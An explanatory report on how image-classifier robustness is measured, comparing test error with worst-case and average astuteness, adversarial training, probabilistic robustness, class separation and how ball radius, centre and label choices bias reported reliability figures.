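# Average astuteness of image classifiers and how it compares with test error

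## What test error, robustness and astuteness measure

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters until its labels match the ones people gave to a large collection of example pictures. The usual measure of a classifier is test error, the share of pictures not used in training that it labels incorrectly. Astuteness is a stricter measure that, in its original form, counts a picture as a success only if the classifier correctly labels the picture and every slightly altered version of it.

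An image classifier receives a picture as a vector of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for greyscale and three for colour. Each image in MNIST, a standard data set of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so its vector has 784 numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard data set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, has 3,072 numbers. In what follows, $x$ is an image's vector, $y$ is its true label and $f(x)$ is the label the classifier returns. Test error is the share of held-out images, those not used in training, for which $f(x) \neq y$.

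Test error is measured on held-out images because a network can fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify others. One small MNIST network in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had a training error of 0% and a test error of 1.64%. Measuring test error takes only one pass over the test set, but the result covers only those exact images. It does not show how the network would classify an image that differs from a test image by a single grey level.

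### Distances and balls

To talk about pictures "near" $x$ one needs a distance. Let $\delta$ be the vector of changes to the pixels. Most of the work on this subject uses one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity size of a change is the largest change to any one pixel, and the L2 size is its ordinary Euclidean length. The two norms can rank changes differently. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both norms. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that neither norm perfectly models human perception. A claim about robustness means little unless it specifies both the norm and the size.

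A ball is the set of all inputs within a stated distance, the radius, of a given image, its centre. In L-infinity the ball is a cube in many dimensions, because each pixel may change by up to the radius independently of the others. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10 among the customary radii. The CIFAR-10 radius is about 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values in an 8-bit image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the same CIFAR-10 radius as 8, in units of these steps, but its MNIST radius is 0.3, three times as large as the one above. It also notes that a radius above 0.5 makes no sense, because anyone who may change each pixel by that much can turn any image a uniform grey.

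### Adversarial examples

A good classifier should give the same label throughout a small ball around an image, because tiny changes to a photograph of a panda leave it a photograph of a panda. Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks do not. For a given image and wrong label, they looked for the smallest L2 change that would make the network return that label, keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. The exact search is too hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This worked on every network and every sample they tried, usually with changes that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda image that a network labels correctly at first but labels "wombat" after a little noise is added.

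The noise in such a picture is far from random. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the small network with 1.64% test error to zero on the training images, using perturbations of typical size 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, gave 0% error on the same images. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

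*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why small changes to an image can greatly change a network's output. Suppose that part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The L-infinity size of the change is $\varepsilon$ however many pixels there are, but its effect on the sum grows with their number. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights, so its effects on the sum mostly cancel. This reasoning is exact for a linear model, but for deep networks it is a hypothesis, which the paper supports with experiments. It also leads to a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the loss, a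 number that grows as the network's output departs from the true label. The attacker then moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

Papers define adversarial examples differently. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, defines one as a nearby input that the model labels differently from the original input. *From Approximation to Emergence* instead compares the model's label for the nearby input with the true label. The two definitions agree when the model classifies the original correctly. When it doesn't, the first definition counts a nearby input that the model classifies correctly as an adversarial example. Comparisons with test error need the true label, so this report uses the second definition from here on. Under that definition, a misclassified image is already an adversarial example with a perturbation of zero.

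### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness training methods, call it the most common and effective empirical approach to worst-case robustness. The standard recipe, from Mądry and colleagues, uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the gradient-sign step repeated many times. For each training image the procedure picks a random starting point in the ball, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, puts the picture back inside the ball if the step has carried it out, and repeats. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a radius of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 seven steps of 2 within a radius of 8. The procedure then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed picture, which keeps its original label, and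 goes on to the next images. With $L$ for the loss and $r$ for the radius, the whole scheme is an attempt to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

where PGD handles the inner maximum and ordinary training the outer minimum. A model that has seen only the images as they are is, by contrast, normally trained.

### Robustness radius and astuteness

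The term astuteness, as used here, comes from *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018), whose definition starts from the robustness radius. The robustness radius of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$, written $\rho(f,x)$, is the shortest distance from $x$ to an input that $f$ labels differently. If $\rho(f,x)$ is 0.2, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the label, whatever the attack.

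It is tempting to demand a minimum robustness radius at every possible input, but that asks too much. Wherever two labels meet there is a boundary, and inputs right beside the boundary have a radius close to zero. Only a classifier with no boundaries at all, one that gives the same answer to everything, could pass. Wang and colleagues therefore considered only inputs drawn from the data distribution. Robustness at radius $r$ is the share of those inputs whose robustness radius is at least $r$. Astuteness adds the requirement that the label be correct:

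$$\mathrm{Ast}(f, r) = \Pr_{(x,y)} \big[\, \rho(f,x) \ge r \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = y \,\big]$$

Their paper covers two labels and Euclidean distance. Yang and colleagues later stated the definition for any number of labels and any distance, including L-infinity. A classifier is astute at an image if it correctly labels every point in the ball around that image, and its astuteness is the probability that this happens. This is worst-case astuteness, because a single misclassified point in the ball makes the classifier fail at that image.

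In a hypothetical test set of ten images, a classifier labels eight correctly, so its test error is 20%. The label stays the same throughout the ball around five of those eight images and changes somewhere in the ball around the other three. Of the two misclassified images, one keeps its wrong label throughout its ball. Robustness is 60%, because six images have a stable label. Worst-case astuteness is 50%, because only five of those six labels are correct.

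Astuteness requires predictions to be correct as well as robust, because a classifier can be robust without being accurate. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier that always outputs "dog". No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust at every radius, but it is useless. On the CIFAR-10 test set, where one image in ten shows a dog, it would have 100% robustness, 10% astuteness and 90% test error. Such classifiers also occur in practice: when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted one fixed class for every input, although normal training could have made the same networks accurate.

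Test error and astuteness can rank two classifiers in opposite orders, even when one of them is as accurate as the data allow. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) constructs a data distribution in which the more likely of two labels alternates so finely that every ball contains regions of both. The most accurate classifier possible follows these alternations and has an astuteness of 0, while a classifier that always gives the same label has an astuteness of 1/2.

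At radius 0, the ball around an image contains only the image itself, so stability is no longer an added requirement and astuteness equals accuracy, as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri note. One minus astuteness is then the error rate that a test set estimates. At a larger radius, any difference between test error and one minus astuteness on the same images comes from the classifier's predictions at other points in the balls around them.

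Astuteness is much harder to measure than accuracy on a test set, which only requires counting correct predictions, because astuteness depends on all the points in every ball. Wang and colleagues say that nobody can measure it directly without a way to certify a lower limit on the robustness radius, and their own experiments measured resistance to standard attacks instead. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) states that the exact computation is NP-hard in general for neural networks, which means that no known method stays practical in all cases as networks grow. An attack may miss a misclassified point, so the share of images still classified correctly under attack, called the adversarial accuracy, is an upper estimate of worst-case astuteness.

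### Errors and accuracies

Some papers report error rates and others report accuracies, so similar figures can mean opposite things. Goodfellow and colleagues report that a normally trained MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, while Mądry and colleagues report that their adversarially trained MNIST network correctly classified 89.3% under their strongest attack. The radii and attacks also differ, so the two results are not directly comparable. Terms vary too. Yang and colleagues use "robust accuracy" as a synonym for astuteness and "clean accuracy" for accuracy on unperturbed test images.

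From this point on, comparisons use errors instead of accuracies. They compare test error with a failure rate over balls, and lower is better for both. An accuracy of 89.3% becomes an error of 10.7%, so "above" in a paper that reports accuracies corresponds to "below" here.

Dong and colleagues found that the failure rate averaged over many balls was higher than test error for their normally trained image models and lower than test error for their adversarially trained ones. A model can't do better on perturbed images than on the originals under the worst-case definition, but it can under their average, which counts the share of each ball that the model misclassifies.

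## Worst-case and average astuteness against test error

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly but gets 1% of the ball around it wrong. Worst-case astuteness counts the image as a complete failure, while an average measure counts it as one hundredth of a failure. This choice determines whether a model's failure rate over balls can be lower than its test error.

Take $m$ images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and let $B_i$ be the ball of radius $r$ around $x_i$. Worst-case unastuteness, which is one minus worst-case astuteness, is

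$$U = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') \neq y_i \text{ for some } x' \in B_i \,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The average version needs the misclassified share of each ball, $\lambda_i$, which is the probability that a random point of the ball gets the wrong label:

$$\lambda_i = \Pr_{x' \sim B_i}\big[\, f(x') \neq y_i \,\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ACU} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i$$

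The second formula is Dong and colleagues' Average Cell Unastuteness (ACU). Their general definition allows some points in a ball to be more likely than others, but for regions this small they assume all points are equally likely. The misclassified share is then the misclassified volume divided by the total volume.

Both formulas average over images and differ only in how they treat the inside of a ball. Other papers distinguish worst-case from average robustness differently. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) defines "mean-case robustness" as the mean distance from an image to the nearest misclassified point, and "worst-case robustness" as the smallest such distance in the whole data set. Mean-case robustness is therefore an average of worst-case distances and does not involve volumes. Worst-case robustness is zero if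 the data set contains any misclassified image, because the paper assigns such an image a distance of zero.

The measures can differ widely, as in the hypothetical test set of ten images with a worst-case astuteness of 50%. Suppose that the classifier misclassifies a tenth of the ball around each of the three correctly classified images whose label changes within the ball. Suppose also that one of the two misclassified images keeps its wrong label throughout its ball, while the other gets the correct label in 60% of its ball. The misclassified shares add up to $3 \times 0.1 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.7$ out of 10, so ACU is 17%, compared with a test error of 20% and a $U$ of 50%.

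### Why the worst case cannot beat test error

The centre of a ball belongs to the ball. If the classifier mislabels $x_i$ itself, then $B_i$ contains a misclassified point, namely $x_i$, and the image fails the worst-case test as well. For every image,

$$\mathbf{1}[\, f(x_i) \neq y_i \,] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}[\, f(x') \neq y_i \text{ for some } x' \in B_i \,]$$

Averaging both sides over the $m$ images gives $e \le U$, where $e$ is the test error. This holds for any model, norm or training method, provided that both figures are computed on the same images with the same labels and each ball is centred on its image. The same reasoning applies to a small ball inside a larger one with the same centre, so $U$ cannot fall as the radius grows.

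The worst-case failure rate on the test images therefore cannot be lower than the test error. If a failure rate is lower, it was either averaged over points inside the balls or computed with different centres or labels from those used for the test error.

The average can be lower than the test error. A single point has no volume, so the label at the centre contributes nothing to $\lambda_i$, and a classifier can mislabel an image and still be right almost everywhere around it. The only fixed relation is that ACU cannot exceed $U$, because a ball's misclassified share is at most 1 and is zero when the ball contains no misclassified point.

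### Losses and recoveries

To see when the average falls below test error, sort the images by whether the classifier gets the centre right. Let the loss rate $a$ be the mean misclassified share of the balls around correctly classified images, and let the recovery rate $b$ be the mean correct share of the balls around misclassified images. A fraction $1-e$ of the images belongs to the first group and contributes $a$ on average. The remaining fraction $e$ contributes $1-b$. Hence

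$$\mathrm{ACU} = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ACU} - e = (1-e)\,a - e\,b$$

ACU is below test error exactly when $(1-e)a$ is less than $eb$, which means the classifier gains more around the images it misclassifies than it loses around the images it classifies correctly. For the ten images, $a$ is $0.3/8 = 0.0375$ and $b$ is $0.6/2 = 0.3$. The identity gives $0.8 \times 0.0375 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.17$, as before.

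Two larger examples use the test errors that Dong and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 models, with invented loss and recovery rates. With $e = 0.0854$, $a = 0.27$ and $b = 0.15$, ACU is $0.247 + 0.073$, or about 0.32, nearly four times the test error. With $e = 0.1628$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.05$, ACU is $0.0084 + 0.1547$, or about 0.163, which is slightly above the test error (0.1630 against 0.1628). Raising the recovery rate from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers ACU to 0.161, below the test error.

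ACU falls below test error only if $b$ is more than $(1-e)/e$ times $a$. This factor is larger for more accurate models because they have fewer mistakes to correct. It is about 5 at a test error of 16.28%, about 11 at 8.54%, and 99 at 1%. A very accurate model must therefore be almost perfectly stable around the images it classifies correctly for its ACU to fall below its test error.

Different loss and recovery rates can produce the same difference between ACU and test error. A classifier that always outputs "dog" has $a = b = 0$, so the difference is exactly zero. At a test error of 16.28%, a model with a loss rate of 9.7% and a recovery rate of 50% would also have a difference of almost zero, although its labels change over large parts of many balls.

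ACU can also be read as the expected error on the test set after adding one random perturbation to each image. If a model's ACU is below its test error, adding this noise would, on average, make it classify the test set more accurately.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two extremes with a single formula. For an image $x$ with label $y$, a random perturbation $\delta$ and a loss $L$, they compute

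$$\Big( \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\, L(f(x+\delta), y)^q \,\big] \Big)^{1/q}$$

and then average over images. At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average loss in the ball. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the maximum remains. The effect is easiest to see with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, although the paper assumes a smooth loss. The formula then reduces to $\lambda^{1/q}$. A ball with a misclassified share of 0.01 scores 0.01 at $q = 1$, 0.1 at $q = 2$ and 0.63 at $q = 10$, and its score approaches 1 as $q$ increases further.

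Rice and colleagues think the robustness people want probably lies somewhere between the worst case and the average. They object to the worst case because it can give full weight to regions that take up almost none of the ball, and to the average because it can overlook small regions that are still large enough to matter. Their clearest example against the worst case is Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, so the worst perturbation can lie arbitrarily far from the image and a worst-case figure is meaningless.

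A value of $q$ on this scale is hard to interpret. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make this criticism in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and propose a tolerance $\rho$ instead. An image fails if the misclassified share of its ball, $\lambda_i$, exceeds $\rho$, and the measure is the share of images that fail. At $\rho = 0.01$, an image passes if the classifier is right on at least 99% of its ball. At $\rho = 0$, the measure matches the worst case except that it ignores misclassified regions with no volume.

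This measure does not check the centre either, so in principle it too can be below test error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, define a similar measure but also require the classifier to label the centre correctly. Every misclassified image fails under their definition, so the failure rate can't be below test error. Two papers may both report "probabilistic robustness" at a tolerance of 0.1 but differ on whether the centre must be labelled correctly.

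Robey and colleagues also trained networks for their measure. For each training image their method draws random perturbations and lowers the mean loss over roughly the worst share $\rho$ of them. They then tested the networks in L-infinity balls with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers. The average comes from 100 random perturbations of each image, and the attack is PGD. Converted from accuracies to errors, the results for these networks are:

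| Data set | Test error | Average error over the ball | Images with more than 1% of the ball misclassified | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.18% | 6.23% | 11.45% | 99.29% |
| SVHN | 5.00% | 5.19% | 8.26% | 96.89% |
| MNIST | 0.68% | 0.75% | 1.46% | 73.97% |

On CIFAR-10, random perturbations raise the error by 0.05 percentage points, while an attacker choosing perturbations from the same ball succeeds on almost every image. The average errors in this table are all slightly above test error, but the paper also reports cases where the average is lower. For example, a PGD-trained network on SVHN has an average error of 8.71% and a test error of 8.81%.

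A simple linear model explains much of the gap between the last two columns. Giraudon and colleagues consider a linear classifier with two labels and a correctly classified image at Euclidean distance $d$ from the boundary between them. If every pixel value receives independent, uniform noise of at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most $\exp(-d^2/2\varepsilon^2)$. At $d = 3\varepsilon$ that is about 1.1%, however many pixels the image has. An attacker with the same limit can change all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by $\varepsilon$ at once, moving the image a Euclidean distance of about $55\varepsilon$. If the classifier's weights are of similar size across the pixels, nearly all of that movement can be towards the boundary. An image at distance $20\varepsilon$ then fails the worst-case test, although the probability that random noise causes a misclassification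 is practically zero.

Robey and colleagues prove a result for two classes with Gaussian distributions, linear classifiers and Euclidean balls. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero and up to one half, the lowest achievable failure rate exceeds the lowest achievable test error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. At $\rho = 0$ the gap does not shrink. In this setting, when there are many dimensions, tolerating even a tiny misclassified share removes nearly all of the loss in accuracy. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but the same pattern appears in the table, where the failure rate stays fairly close to test error at a tolerance of 1% and jumps once an attacker may use the last 1%.

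### Limits set by overlapping classes

Some errors are unavoidable when classes overlap. A small, blurred photograph may show a cat or a dog, and if both labels occur for such a picture, any classifier will sometimes be wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest test error that any classifier could reach on a given data distribution. Zhang and Sun mention a re-annotation of CIFAR-10 in which people gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the images, so overlap is also a practical concern.

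They prove that overlap limits the three kinds of measure to different degrees. The lowest achievable test error is at most the lowest achievable failure rate with a tolerance, which is at most the lowest achievable worst-case unastuteness. The middle limit falls as the tolerance rises. The limits differ because, near a boundary between classes, a worst-case measure penalises a classifier for changing its label even where the correct label changes. With a tolerance, this doesn't count as a failure as long as most of the ball has the same label as its centre.

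A given tolerance weakens the worst-case guarantee more as the number of dimensions grows. Zhang and Sun show that, for a classifier that is optimal under their measure, every image within the tolerance also has a smaller L-infinity ball in which the label never changes. The radius of this ball is $\varepsilon\,(1 - (2\rho)^{1/n})$, where $\varepsilon$ is the original radius, $\rho$ is the tolerance and $n$ is the number of dimensions. With a tolerance of 0.1, this is 55% of the original radius in two dimensions but about 0.05% in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, where the tolerant measure therefore requires almost no worst-case stability. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 2/255 and the same tolerance, a network trained by the method of Robey and colleagues came within 0.2% of the theoretical limit.

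Over the whole data distribution, ACU cannot be lower than the Bayes error, which is the lowest expected test error any procedure can achieve. This is because ACU equals the expected test error of a procedure that adds a random perturbation to each new image and then applies the classifier. An ACU below test error, measured on enough images to rule out chance, therefore implies that the classifier makes some avoidable mistakes.

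When different classes lie more than $2r$ apart, overlap does not limit astuteness. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call the classifier with the highest worst-case astuteness the r-optimal classifier, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri observe that its astuteness on such data is 1. Accuracy alone does not guarantee this, as they show with inputs on a line. One class fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the other fills 0.5 to 1, with equal probability. A histogram classifier, which divides the line into cells and takes a majority vote in each, assigns the empty gap to the second class by default. Its test error is zero, but at a radius of 0.1, the balls around inputs between 0.15 and 0.25 reach into the gap. These inputs make up a fifth of the data, so $U$ is 20%. The misclassified share of their balls rises steadily from zero to one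 half and averages one quarter, so ACU is 5%.

### Attackers and random disturbance

An attacker chooses the perturbation and needs to find only one misclassified point. So for a spam filter or a face-recognition lock, the volume of the misclassified region matters little, and the worst case is the appropriate measure. Sensor noise and compression are not chosen to cause errors. If the disturbance is random and resembles a uniform draw from the ball, $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier fails on image $i$, and ACU is the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen image.

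Dong and colleagues want reliability figures for machines such as underwater inspection vehicles, and they prefer average astuteness to the worst-case measure. They argue that a yes-or-no test gives the same result whether a ball contains one adversarial example or many. They also say that hardly any model will withstand every perturbation of every input, and that all practical applications accept some risk. A failure probability below an agreed threshold is therefore more useful in a safety case than the finding that a failure exists somewhere.

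Averages can hide rare failures. The CIFAR-10 network in the table above has an average error of about 6% but fails on more than 99% of images under attack, and the second figure can't be inferred from the first. The average can still be defended on the grounds that, under random disturbance, a failure matters in proportion to how often it happens. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second, each with fresh random noise, and the classifier gets one in a million wrong, it will fail about once every nine hours. The average correctly predicts that rate, while the worst-case test gives the same result whether the misclassified share is one in a million or one in two.

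This reply fails completely against an attacker, and otherwise holds only if the noise resembles the random noise used to compute the average. A change of light or a smear on the lens shifts many pixels together and may push images into a misclassified region far more often than independent pixel noise would.

Averages can also hide an uneven spread across images. An ACU of 1% may mean that the classifier misclassifies all of one ball in a hundred, or 1% of every ball. Worst-case unastuteness is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. ACU does limit this unevenness, because the share of images with $\lambda_i > \rho$ cannot exceed $\mathrm{ACU}/\rho$. With an ACU of 0.1%, at most 1% of images can have more than a tenth of their ball misclassified. With an ACU of 6% and a tolerance of 1%, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative, so the only remedy is to report the spread of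 the misclassified shares as well as their mean.

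## Choosing the radius, centre and label of each ball

An ACU value depends on the classifier and on the tester's choices of how large the balls are, which images are at their centres, and which label counts as correct in each one. Two teams can therefore test the same network on the same data set and get very different values.

### Radius and the distance between classes

A ball that is too large may have no single correct label. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog lie 0.2 apart in L-infinity, balls of radius 0.15 around them overlap, and any label a classifier gives in the overlap will be wrong for at least one of them. Balls with a radius below 0.1 do not overlap. Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if images of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart. The largest such $r$ is half the smallest distance between two images of different classes.

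These distances come from an exact search, which found the nearest training image with a different label for each training and test image. Restricted ImageNet, in the last row, contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes.

| Data set | Customary radius | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Largest $r$ (half the training distance) |
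|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the distances as three to seven times the usual radii, which fits the first three rows. That ratio uses the full distance, $2r$, so $r$ itself is only about 1.5 to 3.7 times the usual radius in those rows. Dong and colleagues mistakenly apply "three to seven times" to $r$, which doubles the apparent margin, although they use the correct, halved values of $r$ for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

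Yang and colleagues show why separated data allow perfect worst-case astuteness, using a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, an input less than $r$ from a cat image is more than $2r - r = r$ from every other class, so the nearest class is the right one. This classifier needs every possible image of each class, but a real one has only some of them. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a "misalignment problem", in which a sample lies closer to a sample of another class than to its own class. This can happen even in separated data, for example when two cat images are 0.5 apart and a dog image is 0.25 from each.

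The measured $r$ is also fragile, because a single pair of images determines it. SVHN's training set contains one image twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, so the smallest distance between differently labelled images is zero. Yang and colleagues got 0.094 by removing three of the 73,257 images. Restricted ImageNet had three such duplicates, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. Collecting more images can lower the smallest distance but never raise it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only existing images, not the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain hardly any.

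Other kinds of data are less well separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 data sets and found that eight were fully separated, while the other five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. Removing at most 17% of the examples left 11 of the 13 separated with an $r$ of at least 0.00001. An $r$ that small can satisfy the definition and still be useless for choosing a ball, so a claim that data are "r-separated" means little without the value of $r$.

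### How large these balls are

Dong and colleagues choose a radius just below $r$. They use 0.300 for MNIST, where $r$ is 0.369, and 0.100 for CIFAR-10, where $r$ is 0.106. Mądry and colleagues used the same MNIST radius for adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 radius is about 25/255, more than three times the usual 8/255.

The Euclidean length of the noise gives a better sense of these sizes. A uniform draw from an L-infinity ball shifts each pixel value by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The mean square of such a shift is $\varepsilon^2/3$. Adding this up over $d$ pixel values and taking the square root gives a typical length of

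$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \varepsilon \sqrt{d/3}$$

For the MNIST ball, with 784 values, the noise has a length of about 4.85, the same as changing 23 or 24 pixels from black to white. For the CIFAR-10 ball, with 3,072 values, the length is 3.2, compared with 1.0 at the customary radius. Each CIFAR-10 value typically shifts by about 15 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with fewer than 5 at the customary radius. Clipping noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 shortens the noise, to about 3.4 for an MNIST image with only pure black and pure white pixels.

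The length hardly varies between draws. In the CIFAR-10 ball, about 99% of random points have a length within 2% of 3.2. The average therefore describes the classifier's behaviour at roughly one Euclidean distance from the image and barely reflects its behaviour closer in. The ball of radius 8/255 fills less than one part in $10^{1500}$ of the ball of radius 0.1 around the same image. Whether a classifier is right or wrong everywhere in the smaller ball therefore makes no measurable difference to ACU at radius 0.1.

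An ACU at radius 0.1 can't replace one at 8/255. Dong and colleagues did a case study of CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps hospitals predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Its estimated reliability fell as the radius grew.

Another drawback of tying the radius to $r$ is that the ball's size then depends on how much data the tester has. Dong and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data sets of points in a unit square. In a sparse set, $r$ was 0.0044 and they used cells 0.004 wide, while in a dense set, $r$ was 0.0020 and the cells were 0.002 wide. They suggest re-estimating $r$ as labelled data arrive during operation and redrawing the cells when it has changed significantly. This keeps the labels consistent, but ACU values from before and after the change describe cells of different sizes, so a fall in ACU may come from the smaller cells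 alone. In the unit square, Dong and colleagues use "radius" for the full side of a cell, whereas a ball of radius 0.1 around an image extends 0.1 in both directions.

### What sits at the centre

The obvious centres are the test images. Average astuteness and test error then describe the same images, and the previous section's points about loss and recovery rates apply directly. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, which presents an earlier version of Dong and colleagues' method, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) call this a "naive" version of their approach and object that it assumes the test set represents the inputs the classifier will meet in use. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict failures in service, but it matters less for a comparison with test error, which is measured on the same test set.

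With other centres, part of the difference between ACU and test error comes from the change of images. Let $e_c$ be the share of centres that the classifier mislabels. Then

$$\mathrm{ACU} - e = (\mathrm{ACU} - e_c) + (e_c - e)$$

The first bracket is the effect of moving from the centres into the balls around them. The second is the effect of using centres other than the test images. Suppose a classifier has a test error of 10%, mislabels 4% of the centres and has an ACU of 7%. The perturbations add three percentage points of error and the easier centres remove six, so the ACU is three points below test error, but this is not a sign of robustness. Such a gap most likely comes from using training images as centres, since a network usually makes far fewer mistakes on them.

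A grid avoids the need to choose images. Dong and colleagues divide the unit square, their whole input space, into equal cells (250 by 250 in their main example) and average over all of them. The classifier in that example has a test error of 1.80% and an ACU of 0.30%, and they conclude that it is robust. But the grid gives every cell the same weight, while the data cluster around the middle of the square, where the two classes meet and most errors occur. When they weighted the cells by how often inputs are expected to fall in them, the ACU rose to 0.49%. At least part of the low ACU therefore comes from counting large, easy areas where few inputs fall.

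A full grid is infeasible for images. Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into just ten intervals gives $10^{3072}$ cells, nearly all of which contain only meaningless patterns.

Dong and colleagues instead use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, eight for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. The possible lists form the latent space, which has few enough dimensions for the researchers to estimate which kinds of image are common. They then decode a point from the latent space into a "clean" image and build the ball around that image in pixel space.

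A decoded image is a simplified copy of the original. In the underwater-vehicle study, the copies kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background. Blurring could make an image harder to classify or remove a distracting detail, so $e_c$ may be higher or lower than $e$. If decoding changes any pixel value by more than the radius, the original image is outside the ball, and the rule that worst-case unastuteness cannot be lower than test error no longer applies. r-separation also gives less protection, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between original images, and a decoded copy may be closer to another class.

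The choice of images fed to the encoder also matters. In their conclusion, Dong and colleagues describe their method as adding test cases around test-set images. But their comparison with another robustness measure uses 70,000 balls for MNIST, which equals the total number of training and test images. If each image supplied one centre, six in seven centres came from the training set.

Zhao and colleagues divided the latent space into cells and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. In each cell they averaged over pixel-space balls around many sampled points. The radii in their results table, 0.100 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10, are distances in the latent space, so they can't be compared with the pixel radii of 0.300 and 0.100 in the later study.

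### Which label counts as correct

If a ball is centred on an original image and has a radius below $r$, it gets that image's label, because no known image of another class lies inside it.

Most grid cells have no labelled image at the centre, so both studies use the same extra rules for them. If all the labelled data in a cell have the same label, the cell takes that label. If a cell contains no data, the researchers run the classifier under test on random points from it and treat the most common prediction as the correct label. If the data in a cell have conflicting labels, the researchers set its misclassified share to 1 without testing it.

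The rule for empty cells is circular, since the classifier helps to decide what counts as its own mistake. Suppose that there are two classes and the classifier is wrong on 80% of an empty cell. The vote picks the wrong label, and the recorded misclassified share is 20%. If the classifier is wrong on the whole cell, the recorded share is zero. In general, with $p_j$ for the share of the cell that receives label $j$,

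$$\lambda_{\text{recorded}} = 1 - \max_j p_j \;\le\; 1 - p_{\text{true}} = \lambda$$

so the vote can lower ACU but never raise it. Among 1,000 empty cells, 20 that the classifier gets entirely wrong and 980 that it gets entirely right would give a recorded ACU of 0% instead of 2%. The bias favours an ACU below test error, which is what Dong and colleagues found in all three of their grid examples.

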